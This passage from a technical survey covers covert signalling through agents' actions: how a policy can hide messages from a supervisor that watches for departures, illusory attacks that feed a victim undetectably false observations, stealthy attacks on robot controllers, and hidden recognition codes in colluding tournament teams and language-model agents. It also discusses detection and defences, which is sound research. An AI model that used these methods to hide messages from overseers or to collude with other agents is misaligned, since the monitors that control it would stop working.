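Wu and colleagues also trained neural networks to encode and decode messages. When they made the encoder copy the best policy for the wheel game, the receiver got half the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing. In a game of catching a falling ball, the sender transmitted one bit every five moves without error, while the average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. For a robot that sometimes took an extra, unintended step, sending at the same rate reduced the reward much more, from 0.753 to 0.45. But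 when the wheel player's target policy was itself random, choosing one direction 70 per cent of the time, the sender transmitted one bit every five spins with an error rate of 0.3 per cent and almost no further loss of reward.

When the receiver acts on the message, signalling through actions can be worth the sender's loss in performance. In *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (2026), only one of two controllers knows the target that both must reach. This leader departs from its own best policy to inform the other through the system they control, and together they perform nearly as well as they could with a separate channel.

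### Finding a channel

Senders and receivers in these experiments know from the start how they can communicate. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) removed this assumption. In its maze, a receiver must leave by one of two exits, and only a sender in another room knows which is correct. The sender can give a hint only when both agents are in working phone booths, and the sender's room also contains two decoy booths. The reward is 1 for the correct exit and −0.5 for the wrong one, so guessing gives 0.25 on average.

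Agents trained with five existing learning methods never found the working booth and did no better than guessing. The agents get no reward for reaching a booth until they can use it, which they can learn only after reaching it. Lo and colleagues added a reward for the mutual information between the sender's actions and the receiver's observations, which is high only where the sender can affect what the receiver sees. With this reward, the sender learned to reach the booth by the shortest route. The agents then learned what the hints meant in a second stage of training, and their score rose well above 0.25.

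The extra reward also led the sender to prefer a booth that lost no messages over a nearer one that lost half of them. When the sender instead received a fixed bonus for reaching any working booth, it went to the nearer one.

The hints were special actions with no other purpose, so these results do not show that agents can discover signals hidden in ordinary behaviour. The method also needed a simulator of the environment and exact beliefs about its state.

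### When the signal is hidden

Sokota and colleagues suggest that an agent could use their method to communicate secretly. The agent could perform its task as normal while an ally reads a message from its actions, and it could deny having communicated because the actions have their usual probabilities. The experiments measured rewards and decoding errors but not detection, so only the mathematics supports this suggestion.

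The argument depends on what the observer considers normal. If an innocent Alice would always choose A because it gives a higher reward, but she chooses B 40 per cent of the time when signalling, a single B reveals that she is signalling. The relative entropy D(P_C‖P_S) is 0.737 bits per choice, and an observer who raises no false alarms detects her signalling with probability 0.4 after one choice and 0.994 after ten.

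To avoid this, Alice must choose B 40 per cent of the time even when she has no message to send, which loses her 0.4 points per choice. Sending a message loses no further points only because she is already choosing at random. Her score may not reveal the randomness, since the random policies in Cartpole and Pong could still achieve top scores. But an observer who knows how she would otherwise play can compare each of her actions with that.

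The probabilities also match the policy's only when averaged over messages. If Alice sends a 1 every time, she chooses B 80 per cent of the time and earns 3.2 instead of 3.6. *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) addresses this problem for watermarks, which repeat the same identifier many times to show who owns a policy. Its method chooses each action using a shared random number that the message shifts, as in Discop, so every message produces exactly the policy's action probabilities. Encrypting each message with fresh key bits before coupling would have the same effect.

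Chen and Gündüz tested this in three simulated environments with 64 to 1,000 states. For 3-bit messages, the measured total variation distance from the original policy was between 0.006 and 0.030 for every message. The proof gives a distance of zero, so the nonzero measurements presumably come from the limited number of samples. A receiver who saw only the states could decode messages almost perfectly after about 40 to 50 steps.

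For behaviour, the covertext distribution is a policy together with the environment's responses to it. Sometimes an overseer chooses this policy. In *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019) consider a supervisor who gives an agent a reference policy and watches for departures from it. They measure these departures by D(P_S‖P_C), where P_S is the distribution of the agent's paths and P_C is the distribution of paths under the reference policy. Cachin uses the reverse order, D(P_C‖P_S).

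In their example, the reference policy leads to a certain state 10 per cent of the time, and the agent wants to reach it at least 20 per cent of the time. Going there directly every time gives a relative entropy of 3.32 bits. If the agent follows the reference policy 89 per cent of the time and goes there directly otherwise, the relative entropy is 0.06 bits. The supervisor's best test on a single run then has false alarm and miss rates that add up to 0.9, compared with 1 for blind guessing.

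However, the supervisor can prescribe a different action that never leads to this state and still accomplishes the supervisor's task. A single visit to that state then proves the agent disobeyed. Prescribing one fixed action in every state would likewise leave no random choices in which to hide a message, but it would give up the benefits of randomness, such as exploration.

The baseline is less clear for agents that run on language models. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asks such an agent to state the probabilities of its possible next steps, then hides an identifier in the choice while preserving those probabilities. But the stated probabilities may differ from how often the agent would take each step. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly does not claim that the distribution it uses matches the model's true choice probabilities.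 An observer who has seen the agent act without a watermark might therefore notice a difference even if the watermarked choices match the stated probabilities exactly.

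## Illusory attacks: undetectability turned against an agent

An agent can hide a message in its actions by keeping their usual probabilities. Similarly, someone who controls an agent's sensors can deceive it with false observations that have the same probabilities as the true ones. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses Cachin's relative entropy to define how hard such an attack is for its victim to detect. The final version of the paper, which Schroeder de Witt co-authored, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

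Most earlier attacks limited only how far each false observation could be from the true one. But even small changes can produce an impossible sequence of observations. In an example from the 2022 version, an agent crosses a small grid that has lava in the bottom-right cell. A conventional attacker sends the agent into the lava by changing a single observation, but this makes the agent appear to jump diagonally. An agent that knows how it can move would notice the jump. An illusory attacker misreports the agent's position consistently from the start, so every move looks possible.

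### The definition

The victim now plays the observer's part. Its evidence is a trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions during an episode. Let P be the distribution of trajectories without an attack and P_ν the distribution under an attack ν. P takes the place of the covertext distribution, and P_ν that of the stegotext distribution. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's expected total reward, subject to

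D(P‖P_ν) ≤ ε.

The reward depends on what really happens, while the constraint depends only on what the victim sees and does. A perfect illusory attack changes the victim's observations but has D(P‖P_ν) = 0. Cachin's theorem then implies that no test of a trajectory can do better than guessing.

The 2022 version instead required the false observations to be sufficiently likely under the victim's model of the environment. This rules out diagonal jumps but does not preserve how often each observation occurs. If an agent is equally likely to start in either of two cells and the attacker always reports the same one, each report is plausible by itself, but twenty identical reports in a row would be implausible.

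The relative entropy condition also has a loophole, because Cachin's ordering of the two distributions tolerates rare observations that prove an attack. An attacker who interferes in only one episode in ten can do anything in that episode and still keep D(P‖P_ν) to at most 0.152 bits. The episode may reveal the attack, but that matters little if the attacker needs to cause only one crash.

The limit also applies only to a single episode, so a victim may still detect the attack by comparing many episodes, just as an observer can by comparing many letters. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume the attacker does not know how many episodes the victim can collect, and only ε = 0 keeps the attack undetectable for any number of them.

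Control engineers had already met this problem. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defines stealth by the average relative entropy per step, with the two distributions in the reverse of Cachin's order. Like Cachin's average security, this definition allows the total relative entropy to grow until the victim detects the attack. For this reason, *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) and *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) require that no detector's detection rate ever exceed its false alarm rate by more than ε. An attacker can guarantee this by keeping the total relative entropy below a fixed limit throughout the attack.

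### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and chooses between two actions, and the episode ends with a reward. Without an attack, the victim's average reward is 1.

An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0. But the victim then sees state 1 in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and the relative entropy is

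(1/3) log₂ ((1/3)/(2/3)) + (2/3) log₂ ((2/3)/(1/3)) = −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 bit.

Over 30 episodes, the victim sees state 1 about ten times normally and about twenty times under this attack. If it raises the alarm when it sees state 1 fifteen or more times, its rates of false alarms and missed attacks are both below 5 per cent.

In the paper's plot for this example, the relative entropy of the strongest attack is about 0.11. Direct calculation gives 0.333 bits, or 0.231 with the natural logarithms usual in machine learning, and even the smaller figure is about twice the plotted value. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

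A perfect attacker always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half the time. The table gives the probability of each combination.

| | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| True state 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The table is a coupling of the state's distribution with itself, so the victim sees each state exactly as often as usual. The attacker chooses the coupling that harms the victim most, whereas Alice chooses the one that gives Bob the most information.

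The victim now acts correctly only when the environment is in state 2 and the attacker reports it truthfully, which happens a third of the time. Its average reward is 1/6. If wrong actions earn nothing, the correct action must earn 1/2 in state 2 and 2 in state 1. The attacker does most of the damage by always misreporting state 1, the more valuable state.

An attacker who accepts some risk of detection can do more harm by misreporting state 2 three quarters of the time, which makes both states appear equally often. This halves the victim's reward again, to 1/12, at a relative entropy of 0.082 bits.

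A perfect attack is possible only if the environment is random. If it always started in state 1, the victim would know the state in advance, and a report of any other state would reveal the attack.

### Replacing the environment with a simulation

In a longer episode, the false observations must also change correctly in response to the victim's actions. The attacker can do this by reporting a false starting state and then simulating what would have happened from there.

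Suppose the victim is playing Cartpole and the pole starts out leaning slightly right. The attacker reports the mirror image, a pole leaning slightly left. The victim pushes the cart left to get it under the pole, which makes the real pole fall faster. The attacker's simulation then shows the simulated pole coming upright. Nothing in the observations is unusual, because the mirrored starting state is just as likely as the real one and the simulation follows the environment's own rules. Testing the controls would not reveal the attack either, because the simulation responds correctly to every action.

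Mirroring is one perfect attack, but not necessarily the most harmful. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for detectability. The penalty's weight rises when the attack exceeds its detectability limit and falls when the attack stays below it. Relative entropy between whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so the penalty instead uses the squared difference between each false observation and the one expected under the environment's rules, given the previous false observation and the victim's action. This difference is averaged over the last 50 steps. A small average does not prove that the relative entropy is small, so these learned attacks have no guarantee of undetectability in Cachin's sense.

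### Tests on four control tasks

The experiments used Cartpole, a pendulum that the victim must hold upright, and two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, that must move forward. Each test ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The detector, PEDM (Haider et al., 2023), compares observations with a learned model's predictions. A further rule adds up the anomaly scores and raises an alarm when the total is too high. Franzmeyer and colleagues set this rule to raise false alarms in 3 per cent of normal episodes.

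The table gives the victim's average reward, with the percentage of episodes that set off the alarm in brackets. The earlier attack, SA-MDP, also uses reinforcement learning but limits only the size of each change. On the rescaled observations, that limit was 0.2 for both SA-MDP and the learned illusory attack, and 1 for the perfect attack.

| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory attack | Perfect attack |
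|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Cartpole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

SA-MDP does more damage than the illusory attacks on every task, but the detector nearly always catches it. Even when the size of each change is limited to 0.05, the detector catches SA-MDP in 76 to 100 per cent of episodes. If an alarm makes the victim switch to a safe fallback, the illusory attacks do far more harm than SA-MDP. Hopper is a partial exception, because mirroring the starting state reduces the reward by less than a third.

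For the perfect attack, the alarm rates match those of normal episodes, as the theory predicts. The low rates for the learned attack are weaker evidence of undetectability, because the attack's penalty and the detector measure much the same error in predicting each step from the previous one. A detector that measures something else might detect the attack more often.

The HalfCheetah result suggests that a victim could detect the learned attack by counting alarms and noticing that there were too few. The alarm never went off under this attack, whereas in normal conditions the chance of 200 episodes without an alarm is only about 0.2 per cent. The false observations were probably too regular because the attacker had learned to keep them close to the predicted values.

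### The study with human participants

Ten graduate-level students watched an introductory video of a normal system and then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. The pendulum clips were 100 frames long and the Cartpole clips were ten. For this study, the learned illusory attack had an extra penalty on its largest deviations.

The students marked 34 per cent of the normal clips as different, 32 per cent of the clips with an illusory attack, 81 per cent of those with SA-MDP and 83 per cent of those with another conventional attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that the students could not tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour.

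The study shows that the conventional attacks were much easier to spot, but it is too small to show that the illusory attacks were undetectable. The percentages for normal and illusory clips are consistent with 108 judgements each, which gives the difference between them a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A study of this size could therefore miss a real tendency for students to mark illusory clips as different 10 points more often than normal ones. The true margin is probably wider, since judgements by the same person are not independent.

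The published percentages fit nine participants, not ten, each judging six clips of each kind. Every stated margin is exactly a third of its estimate, which would be unlikely if the margins measured variation between people. The students also had little basis for their judgments, since they marked a third of the normal clips as different and could not control the system themselves. An experienced operator with a joystick might do better.

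### What the attacker needs

A perfect attacker must know the environment's rules well enough to simulate it in real time, because the victim could detect errors in the simulation. Franzmeyer and colleagues used the same physics engines that ran the tasks. The attacker must also control everything the victim observes, including any information about the victim's reward. A victim that learned its true score during the episode would notice that the score did not match what it saw. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim does not learn its score during the episode.

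An attacker can exploit the symmetry of some real machines to deceive their controllers without simulating the machines. *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* (Ueda and Blevins, 2024) reports experiments that changed the signals between a six-axis industrial robot arm and its controller. For example, an attacker can mirror both the commands sent to the arm and the measurements sent back, so that the arm moves the wrong way while the controller receives measurements that match its original commands. Scaling and shearing the arm's path also worked, and the error observed at the controller was similar to its normal error. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (Ueda and Kwon, 2024) demonstrates similar attacks on a small wheeled robot.

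Camera images are harder to fake, because a simulation must produce every pixel. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the original illusory attacks do not scale to images. They instead train an image generator on recordings of the environment to produce a plausible next frame from the previous ones. In their driving example, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. One version of the attack removes the pedestrian, and the other shows the car already past the crossing.

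On the Atari game Freeway, where an undefended agent normally scores 34, the imaginary-trajectory attack reduced a defended agent's score to about 11, while a conventional attack that changed individual pixels left it at 29. Sun and colleagues require only that each false frame be possible given the frames before it. This requirement, like that of the 2022 version of illusory attacks, does not preserve frequencies, so it does not bound detection in Cachin's sense.

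A later comparison, *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. It tested several attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that remembers past images in an internal state. Its version of the illusory attack reduced the agent's reward by 16.5 per cent on a walking task and 23.8 per cent in Pong, compared with 26 and 86 per cent for the paper's own method. But all the attacks had the same limit on changes to each pixel. An illusory attack in the original sense may replace the whole image, so the comparison does not show how much damage such an attack could do.

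An attacker who is present during training does not need to know the environment's rules. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) considers an attacker who randomly alters the states that an agent perceives while it is learning. The agent then learns false rules and chooses the best policy for them. The training observations were already altered, so comparing later observations with them would not reveal the attack.

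### Defences

Making the victim's policy less sensitive to its observations helps mainly against small changes, but a perfect attack can replace the observations completely. Randomised smoothing, for example, reduces this sensitivity. It lowered SA-MDP's normalised damage score from 85 to 50 per cent when the limit on changes was 0.05, but only from 87 to 72 per cent when the limit was 0.2.

The victim cannot easily plan around an attack either. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that the attacked environment is equivalent to one with a hidden state that includes everything the victim has seen and done. This state grows without limit, so finding the best policy is intractable even for a victim that knows the attacker's strategy.

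A sensor that the attacker cannot reach is more useful, because the victim can compare its readings with those from the other sensors. In another example from the 2022 version, an agent finds an unmarked goal using two coloured landmarks, and the attacker can change only where the landmarks appear to be. The attacker sends the agent to the wrong place by shifting both landmarks in the same direction. But this also changes the apparent distance between the landmarks and the walls, so the agent could detect the attack and navigate by the walls instead. Sun and colleagues note that even one true observation can expose an imaginary trajectory if it arrives before the damage is done.

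The benefit of a trustworthy sensor depends on what it measures and whether the victim has learned to use it. In one Cartpole experiment, the victim saw either the pole or the cart correctly while the attacker falsified the rest. Without special training, the victim scored about 10 or less out of 500 in either case. After training alongside an attacker, it scored 182 when it saw the true pole and 16 when it saw the true cart.

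Better anomaly detection can help against imperfect attacks. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DEXTER, partly in response to illusory attacks. DEXTER checks for patterns across many observations instead of one step at a time. It generally did better than PEDM on minor anomalies and worse on severe ones, so the paper suggests using both. More recent results also support combining them. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one test broke the usual correlations between observations. PEDM scored 0.957 on it, the best of eleven methods, while DEXTER scored 0.757. In a test that rescaled the environment's dynamics, DEXTER scored 0.874 and PEDM 0.727. Neither test involved an attacker who imitates normal behaviour, and no detector that uses only the victim's trajectory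 can help against a perfect attack.

The remaining defence is to stop the attacker from changing the observations. Encrypting the channel is not always enough. *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (2024) examines a remotely controlled robot arm whose signals use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The same property lets an attacker without the key alter a ciphertext so that the encrypted number changes predictably, for example by reversing its sign. The attacker can therefore mirror the robot's movements without reading them. Preventing this requires authentication, so that the receiver can tell whether a signal has been altered. The sensor must also be out of the attacker's reach, because authentication cannot correct a measurement that was false before it entered the channel.

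## Recognising allies by hidden signals

Agents that want to form an alliance also need a kind of authentication, because each has to work out which of the others are allies, often in front of rivals who would object. They can use a recognition signal, pre-arranged or improvised, by which two agents identify each other. Cachin's model leaves this step out, since Bob already knows whether Alice is active. An agent looking for allies has to learn this from the signal.

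### The prisoner's dilemma contest of 2004

The best-documented case comes from a computer tournament. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but players who meet over many rounds can do better by cooperating. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had held two tournaments in which programs played this repeated game, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, won both.

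The organisers of a twentieth-anniversary contest in 2004 invited people to enter several programs instead of one. They also added a league with noise, in which random errors sometimes turned cooperation into defection or the reverse. If two tit-for-tat programs are cooperating and an error makes one defect, the other retaliates, and before long both score about as badly as if they were choosing at random.

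*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how a team of programs from the University of Southampton won. Every program in the team began each game with a fixed sequence of moves and compared its opponent's first moves with two code words, one identifying the team's leader and the other its ordinary members. When the university announced the win, it noted that the programs had no outside means of communication, so they had to identify one another through their moves.

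After the opening, two ordinary members cooperated with each other for the rest of the game. They had no need to retaliate, so accidental defections did little harm. An ordinary member always defected against strangers and always cooperated with the leader, which always defected against it. The leader played tit-for-tat against strangers.

Over 200 rounds, a leader can gain up to 1,000 points from each member that sacrifices its own score, while a rival that answers defection with defection gets only about 200. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated on this basis that 100 more members would have lifted their own team's leader from sixth place to first in the standard league.

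### Recognition as a coding problem

A long opening leaves fewer rounds in which to help the leader, but a short one lets strangers match it by chance. If a stranger plays at random, it matches one of two code words of L moves with probability

2/2^L.

For seven moves this is 1.6 per cent. Rogers and colleagues found that in simulations without noise, openings of about seven moves worked best, regardless of team size or the number of rivals.

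With noise, two allies recognise each other only if both complete the opening without an error. If one move in ten goes wrong, the probability of this is

0.9^(2L).

With a seven-move signal, allies have only a 23 per cent chance of recognising each other. The best length in the noisy simulations was three moves, but even then allies recognised each other only 53 per cent of the time, and a quarter of random strangers passed for team members.

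Rogers and colleagues point out that this is the standard problem of sending a message over a noisy channel. The usual solution is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant symbols so that the receiver can work out what the sender meant. Their first choice was a Hamming code, which turns a word of four symbols into seven moves. The last three moves are checks. One version makes the number of cooperations even in each of these groups:

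- moves 1, 2, 4 and 5
- moves 1, 3, 4 and 6
- moves 2, 3, 4 and 7

If the word is CDCC, where C means cooperate and D means defect, the three checks are D, C and D, so the program plays CDCCDCD. If noise turns the third move into a defection, the ally sees CDDCDCD. The number of cooperations is still even in the group with moves 1, 2, 4 and 5, but it is odd in the other two groups. Only the third move is in both of those groups but not in the first, so the ally can identify and correct the error.

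This works for any single error. One program's seven moves contain at most one error with probability

0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.850,

and two allies recognise each other with probability 0.850², or 72 per cent. A longer code, known as BCH after its inventors, turns five symbols into 15 moves and corrects up to three errors. The table gives Rogers and colleagues' figures. Its last column shows the leader's score divided by the score of an ordinary tit-for-tat program, when a team of five played against 18 other strategies.

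| Opening | Moves | Random strangers rejected | Allies recognised | Leader's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 3 | 75.0% | 53.1% | 1.141 |
| One Hamming block | 7 | 87.5% | 72.3% | 1.184 |
| Two Hamming blocks | 14 | 99.2% | 52.7% | 1.159 |
| BCH | 15 | 93.7% | 89.2% | 1.221 |

Two Hamming blocks reject nearly all strangers, but each block can correct only one error, and two allies recognise each other only if both blocks from each program are decoded correctly. The BCH code does better with almost the same number of moves because it can correct up to three errors anywhere in the signal. It brought the leader's advantage close to the best result achieved without noise.

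With the BCH code, a team of two programs won 48 per cent of simulated tournaments, a team of three won 86 per cent and a team of five won 96 per cent. In the five-program team, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round and its helpers about 2.29, while the best rival averaged 2.22. The helpers lost points to the leader but gained more by cooperating reliably with one another.

### The contests of 2004 and 2005

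In 2004 Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs, 112 of the 223 entrants. Its teams used the one-block Hamming code, and the winning leader scored 13 per cent more than the best program from any other group. For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton switched to the BCH code and won the noisy league again, by 5 per cent.

By then many others had entered teams too. Slany and Kienreich's CosaNostra team won the standard league of 2005, which had 192 entrants and no noise. The team consisted of a "Godfather" and 20 "Hitmen" that let the Godfather exploit them. In the noisy league, most of the other teams did much worse than they had without noise. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to the teams' lack of error correction.

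Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, give a less flattering account of the noisy league. Their program, DBS, belonged to no team. It learned how its opponent usually behaved and waited before retaliating, to see whether an unexpected defection was an accident. The best version came third out of 165 entrants with 408.0 points, behind two team leaders with 433.8 and 414.1. But the winning leader and its 19 helpers averaged 379.9 points, and the other team averaged 351.7. All nine versions of DBS beat both averages. According to Au and Nau's analysis, the best DBS would have beaten both leaders if teams had had fewer than ten programs.

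The helpers generally outperformed honest programs in Southampton's simulations, but not in the contest. The 18 test strategies in those simulations coped badly with noise, while DBS coped well. The leader won the contest by using recognition signals, but the average program gained more from handling noise well.

### Collusion at Connect-4

The prisoner's dilemma gives players only two moves, and an unusual opening loses points. In other games, a player may have several equally good moves and can signal by choosing among them without weakening their play. Murdoch and Zieliński used this method to win a programming competition at Cambridge University, as they describe in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* (2004).

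The programs played a version of Connect-4 in which players drop tokens into seven columns and try to get four in a row. The organisers had added the option to pass to make standard strategies useless, but this also allowed a careful player to always force a draw. Murdoch and Zieliński did this by dividing part of the board into pairs of squares so that every possible line of four included at least one complete pair or one square that their program could deny its opponent. Whenever the opponent took one square of a pair, the program took the other if it needed to.

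A program that always draws does not win a league. Murdoch, Zieliński and a colleague therefore entered a total of 30 programs: two "Foxes", four "Roosters" and 24 "Chickens". Chickens lost on purpose to Foxes and Roosters, and Roosters lost on purpose to Foxes. Against everyone else, they all aimed for at least a draw.

The programs recognised each other by their choice among equivalent moves. At each turn, a program listed the moves that would preserve the draw and used a pseudorandom number generator to pick one. The generator started from a shared secret, so an ally could predict the choice. After ten moves there were between 960 and 5,760 possible sequences, depending on which kinds of program were playing. If the opponent had made every expected move, the program meant to lose passed until the game ended. A stranger who picked equivalent moves at random would have at most a 1 in 960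 chance of passing this test. The organisers' system transmitted every move exactly, so the programs did not have to deal with noise.

Both Foxes finished the league with 142 points, and Roosters took the next four places. The best independent program had 99. Only the top five went on to the knockout stage, so every qualifier belonged to the group. The rules forbade open communication between programs but did not explicitly forbid collusion, which neither the organisers nor the other entrants expected.

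### The secret handshake and its imitators

Recognition signals can also spread through a population without a designer. *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson, 1989) describes this process, which its subtitle calls the secret handshake. The idea applies to games with more than one evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everybody follows it. In such games, a population can get stuck with a poor strategy.

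In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters who both go after a stag get 4 points each, and two who both go after hares get 2. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 3. If everyone hunts hares, a lone stag hunter starves. But suppose a few mutants carry a visible mark that costs them nothing. They hunt stags with others who carry the mark and hares with everybody else. If they make up a fraction x of the population, they earn

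4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x

on average, while the rest still earn 2. The mutants therefore do better however rare they are, and their numbers grow.

The handshake is weak because anyone can copy a mark that carries no penalty. An imitator who carries the mark but always hunts hares gets 3 points from each true mutant, who gets nothing. With these payoffs, imitators do better than true mutants once they are more than half as numerous. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator who defects gets 5 points from an ally instead of 3, so imitators do better even when they are rare.

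Both tournament teams took precautions against this. Southampton's ordinary members checked that a supposed fellow member kept cooperating, allowing for some noise, and defected if it did not. An impostor could still exploit them by playing the leader's code word. But ordinary members never played that code word, and each pair of programs met only once, so a rival had little chance to learn it.

In the CosaNostra team, the Godfather and the Hitman repeated their signal during the game. Each time, the Godfather used two moves to announce how many rounds would pass before the next signal, anywhere from 8 to 26. A program that matched the opening by chance would almost certainly miss a later signal. This protected only against rivals who did not know the protocol. Anyone with the source code, which Slany and Kienreich later published, could have played the Godfather's part perfectly.

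### Undetectable or merely unwatched

Suppose an ally always plays the agreed opening and an innocent player plays it with probability q. An observer who knows the opening and flags everyone who plays it will catch every ally and wrongly accuse a fraction q of innocent players. In the notation of Cachin's test, α = q and β = 0.

Cachin's relative entropy D(P_C‖P_S) is infinite here unless q = 1, because innocent players sometimes play openings that an ally never plays. The reverse order, D(P_S‖P_C), gives log₂ (1/q). For a seven-move opening and opponents who play at random, this is 7 bits. An observer who never misses an ally must then raise false alarms with probability at least 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. Flagging every player who uses the opening achieves this minimum.

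No choice of opening lets the allies recognise one another reliably and also stay hidden from a knowledgeable observer. The probability q is also the chance that an ally mistakes an innocent player for a friend, so the team wants q to be small. Southampton tested every possible pair of code words against its collection of known strategies and picked a pair that gave few mistakes. This made the signal easier for allies to recognise, but it would have helped a knowledgeable observer just as much. A team that opened with seven cooperations, as many innocent programs do, would be hard to detect, but its members could not recognise one another.

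Noise makes little difference, since an observer can correct errors too. An observer who knew Southampton's two BCH code words could flag every opening within three moves of either. This would catch 94 per cent of the team's programs in a single game. Of the 32,768 possible openings, 576 lie within three moves of each code word, so the observer would wrongly accuse 3.5 per cent of players who move at random.

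An observer who did not know the code words could still have noticed the teams of 2004. The 27 ordinary members of one team each played more than 200 opponents and began every game the same way, for a total of about 6,000 openings. Even with one error in ten moves, nearly half of these would still be identical. Random players would produce that opening less than 1 per cent of the time.

Nobody had much reason to look for the signals. The organisers had records of every game but had explicitly allowed teams. Rival programs might have benefited from detecting them, but each played a given opponent in only one game.

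A shared key can let allies recognise a signal that observers cannot detect, and the Connect-4 programs came closer to this. If innocent players chose equally often among equivalent moves, and allies used fresh key bits in every game, the allies' openings would have the same distribution as everyone else's. An ally with the key would still be wrong only once in 960 games. The key would also keep out imitators, because copying the opening from one game would not help in the next.

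Neither condition held. Murdoch and Zieliński assumed that rivals chose at random only because they knew nothing about those rivals, and real programs often have fixed preferences. Their own programs appear to have been deterministic, since the two researchers could check every possible game between colluders in advance, so the same opening would recur whenever the same two kinds of program met. Replacing Southampton's code words with such a key would not have worked, because few innocent programs open the prisoner's dilemma with random moves.

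At best, the key hid the handshake but not what the allies did after recognising each other, which was even more conspicuous. A typical Chicken lost 12 of its 84 matches, all to the six programs it was designed to help, by passing until the game ended.

These channels could therefore have been detected, but nobody was watching them. An accusation could still have been wrong, though. In 2005 there was also a league without teams, in which Slany and Kienreich's own single program came a close second. They suspected the winner of collusion, because two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with it while it defected. Then they found that the same two programs had done this for their own entry, without any arrangement. Both the winner and their entry occasionally tried to restore cooperation after a run of defections, and this apparently triggered the helpful behaviour by accident. The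 value of q can therefore be much higher for real programs than for random ones.

Slany and Kienreich also tested the organisers' vigilance by entering two colluding programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the covering email. Nobody seems to have noticed, and one of the programs came fifth in the standard league of 2005.

They argue that such collusion is also undetectable in principle, and prove that no algorithm can always tell from two programs' source code whether they will collude. They simplify collusion to mean that one program defects for a certain number of rounds while the other cooperates. An algorithm that could always predict this could also predict whether any program will stop running, which Alan Turing proved impossible. But the proof depends on programs that may run forever. In a tournament each game has a limited number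 of rounds, so the organisers can let two programs play and see what they do.

### Language models that exchange numbers

The designers of these programs had agreed on a signal in advance, but language-model agents might improvise one. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) examined whether such agents could coordinate by sending each other only numbers. The first version, published in January, tested only GPT-4o. A larger version in October, with 26,880 games, added Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

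Two copies of the same model played one of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony. In Snowdrift, each player would prefer the other to clear a blocked road, but both lose if neither does. In Harmony, cooperation is always best. Each agent's instructions specified whether it was cooperative or selfish, but not which its partner was. Some games lasted one round and others ten.

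Before choosing, the agents in some games wrote to each other in English, and in others they had no contact. In the main experiment, they had to send a message of exactly ten numbers and nothing else. For comparison, other agents had to write ten random numbers, with no mention of a message, or saw numbers from an ordinary random number generator. Each numerical condition had a decimal and a hexadecimal version.

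The numbers meant as messages were far from random. Buscemi and colleagues measured their entropy as a fraction of the maximum. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with decimal numbers, it was 0.39 for GPT-4o's messages, 0.96 for the numbers it wrote at random and 0.98 for those from the generator. All four models relied on a few numbers, mostly taken from the game's payoffs. In Harmony, where mutual cooperation pays 5, the number 5 made up 65 per cent of what GPT-4o sent.

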